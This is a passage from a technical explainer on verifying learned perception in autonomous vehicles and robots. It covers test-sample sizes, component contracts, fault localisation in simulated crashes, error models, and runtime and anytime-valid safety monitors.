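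The rule also assumes that trials are independent. A test set of 30,000 frames may show only 300 pedestrians, each for 100 frames. If a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame misses them in all 100, the test set amounts to only 300 trials. It then rules out failure rates above 1 in 100, rather than above 1 in 10,000.

Dividing a system into components can increase the amount of testing needed. In the earlier example, ten equal contracts must all hold with 99.99% probability. At 95% confidence, testing the whole car would take 30,000 encounters, while testing the components separately takes 300,000 trials for each one. Even then, the chance that at least one of the ten claims is wrong could be as high as 50%. To have 95% confidence in all ten together, each claim needs 99.5% confidence, which raises the number of trials to about 530,000 per component.

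Contracts can still save effort if component trials are much easier to run than road tests, for example when engineers can replay recorded images. Proofs help even more, because if the team can prove that the other nine components meet their contracts, the detector can have the whole risk allowance and needs only 30,000 trials.

Retraining the detector invalidates its test results, because the new network may fail in different places. But the team doesn't have to repeat the whole analysis. In *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta say that a proof of composition must show that the component contracts together imply the system contract, and that the system's assumptions plus the other components' contracts imply each component's assumptions. Neither condition refers to the network inside the detector, so the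 proof still applies if the retrained detector satisfies the old contract. Even repeating the proof took a computer only a few seconds in their study. However, the proof does not protect a consumer that relied on behavior of the old version that was not in the contract.

### Using contracts to locate faults

Goyal and colleagues used contracts to find out which part of a simulated car was at fault in a crash. They tested InterFuser, an existing AI driving system, on a three-lane motorway in CARLA with two other cars. The perception contract required the system to estimate each of those cars' positions to within 2 metres and place it in the correct lane. The control contract required the car to brake whenever the estimated gap ahead was no more than its braking distance plus 1 metre. The researchers proved that these contracts and a model of the surroundings together ruled out front-end crashes,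 then checked the contracts on 288 simulated runs.

The car crashed in 62 runs. For each crash, the researchers examined the unbroken period of danger just before it. Their counts imply this breakdown:

| Contracts broken before the crash | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Perception and control | 51 |
| Perception only | 7 |
| Control only | 1 |
| Neither | 3 |

The monitors therefore narrowed the fault to one component in only eight crashes. Dividing control into a planner and a braking decision helped only a little, because both parts broke their contracts in 41 of the 52 crashes that involved a control violation. A broken contract also does not prove what caused a crash. According to the study's formula, braking after danger had begun could have prevented only one of the 62 crashes.

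The three crashes with no broken contract were also useful because the proof had ruled them out, so they revealed an error in the contracts or in how the researchers had applied them to the simulator. In these runs, another car changing lanes hit the test car from behind and dragged it forward, and the researchers' crash check counted this as a front-end collision. "Crash" had a different meaning in the contract than in the simulation.

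Goyal and colleagues compared the system's estimates with true positions from the simulator. A car on the road has no access to true positions, so their monitors are for testing and debugging before deployment.

### What a broken contract leaves unknown

According to Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, contracts ensure safety when components meet them but "cannot quantify system safety if the contracts are not met". In Goyal and colleagues' results, for example, perception broke its contract at some point in 169 of the 288 runs, so at least 107 runs had a violation but no crash, and no one could have predicted that proportion from the contract alone.

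Watson and colleagues instead use a separate error model, like the one described earlier for TaxiNet, for each environmental condition. TaxiNet estimated the plane's heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones. Pooling equal numbers of both would give about 73%, which is too low for bright images and too high for dark ones.

The method calculates the risk for each stretch of a journey and then combines the results. For example, if a bright stretch has a 1% chance of error and a dark one has a 10% chance, the total is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10, or 10.9%. The actual calculation also tracks where the plane is likely to be when the light changes, because a plane already near the edge is at greater risk. Other rules bound the risk when nobody knows the order of the conditions in advance. But experts still have to list the conditions and supply images for each, and, as with the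 earlier model, the estimate of the risk from persistent errors can be wrong.

A contract that defines what the network should achieve can be combined with an error model that estimates the danger when the network falls short.

### Moving from the test data to the road

Evidence from a simulator or a test site may not apply elsewhere. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) write that nobody had investigated perception contracts under visual conditions other than those used to build them. They therefore calculate how well the old evidence fits a new environment.

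The team first records how often the perception component gives each estimate in each state, and puts a confidence interval around every frequency. If an estimate is right in 90 of 100 images, for example, a 95% interval runs from about 82% to 95%. A model checker then finds the least safe system consistent with all the intervals. After collecting data in the new environment, the team calculates the probability that the new frequencies fall inside the old intervals. If 88 of 100 new estimates are correct, that probability is about 90% and the old safety result remains fairly credible, but if only 70 are correct, the probability is well under 1%.

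Wider intervals make the model more likely to cover the new environment but weaken the safety guarantee. The method still needs true states for the new data, so a team would have to collect that data on an instrumented site. It also assumes that test runs are independent. Peper and colleagues prefer to summarise the result by the median over all states, because the minimum is too sensitive to states with little data. However, a good median could hide a poor match in the few states where a pedestrian is close.

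### Checking assumptions while the system runs

A deployed system usually has only its own estimate of the true state. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) learn a hidden Markov model from simulated runs that record both the true states and the sensor readings. The model relates unseen states to observations and gives each transition probability as a range. A runtime monitor uses the model to calculate the chance of a safety violation within a set number of steps, taking the values in those ranges that give the highest risk.

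Suppose a vehicle is on the runway in 5% of landings, and perception misses it between 10% and 30% of the time. After one report that the runway is clear, the chance that a vehicle is there is between 0.5% and 1.6%. The monitor uses 1.6% because it is designed to overestimate the risk, but it does so reliably only if the true system lies within the learned ranges. If the model treats repeated misses as independent, three clear reports reduce the figure to 0.14%, even though the extra reports do not make a vehicle that perception persistently misses any less likely to be there. Engineers could add "hard to see" as a hidden state, but only if they anticipated the problem.

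Some properties, such as whether a robot's gripper is holding an object, are difficult to express with measured quantities. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead compare camera images with reference images. A pretrained network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar scenes. In one example, the rule that the object stays ungrasped requires the distance from the reference images to be no more than 0.409. Successive distances of 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427 break the rule at the fourth image.

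A monitor that compares embedding distances with a threshold makes some assumptions about meaning checkable, but it also uses the output of another learned component. It relies on those distances reflecting the distinction engineers care about. Its calibrated threshold also depends on the assumption that data in use come from the same distribution as the calibration data, so the monitor may become unreliable when conditions change.

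Repeated checking makes a false alarm more likely. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run 100 times on independent data, has a 99.4% chance of raising at least one. An anytime-valid test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often engineers look at the result.

Suppose a contract limits the chance of a miss to 5% in every frame, whatever happened in earlier frames. The monitor starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it after each frame by

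1 + λ(*X* − 0.05),

where *X* is 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection. The monitor must choose λ before it sees the result. With λ = 5, a miss multiplies the score by 5.75 and a detection multiplies it by 0.75. If the contract holds, the score cannot grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Two misses at the start raise it to 33 and trigger an alarm. The test is therefore sensitive to the runs of misses that the planner's team overlooked, but another sensor has to confirm that a pedestrian was there.

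*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test to a different assumption. A barrier certificate assigns every state a number that is at least 1 in unsafe states and does not rise on average as the system runs. If the number starts at 0.05, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 5%. The monitor tests whether the number is rising on average. It adjusts λ based on recent evidence, setting it to zero when that evidence supports the certificate.

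The monitor was tested on a robot arm with a learned control policy, in 180 runs with deliberate faults such as rotated commands. When the monitor raised an alarm, the arm stopped.

| Setting | Limit on false alarms | Runs that left the safe workspace |
|---|---|---|
| No stop | – | 46.11% |
| Standard alarm threshold | 10% | 22.22% |
| Lower threshold early in the run | about 27% | 10.56% |

The monitor raised no alarms in fault-free runs, even with the lower threshold. However, stopping the arm did not help the robot complete its task in faulty runs. It completed the task in 5.56% of them with the lower threshold, compared with 6.67% without the monitor.

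The monitor checks for evidence against the certificate and does not predict an imminent accident. Some faults pushed the arm out of the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated. The method also requires the system's state at every step. Cao and colleagues leave partly observable systems to future work, and these include any car whose only information about pedestrians comes from its detector.
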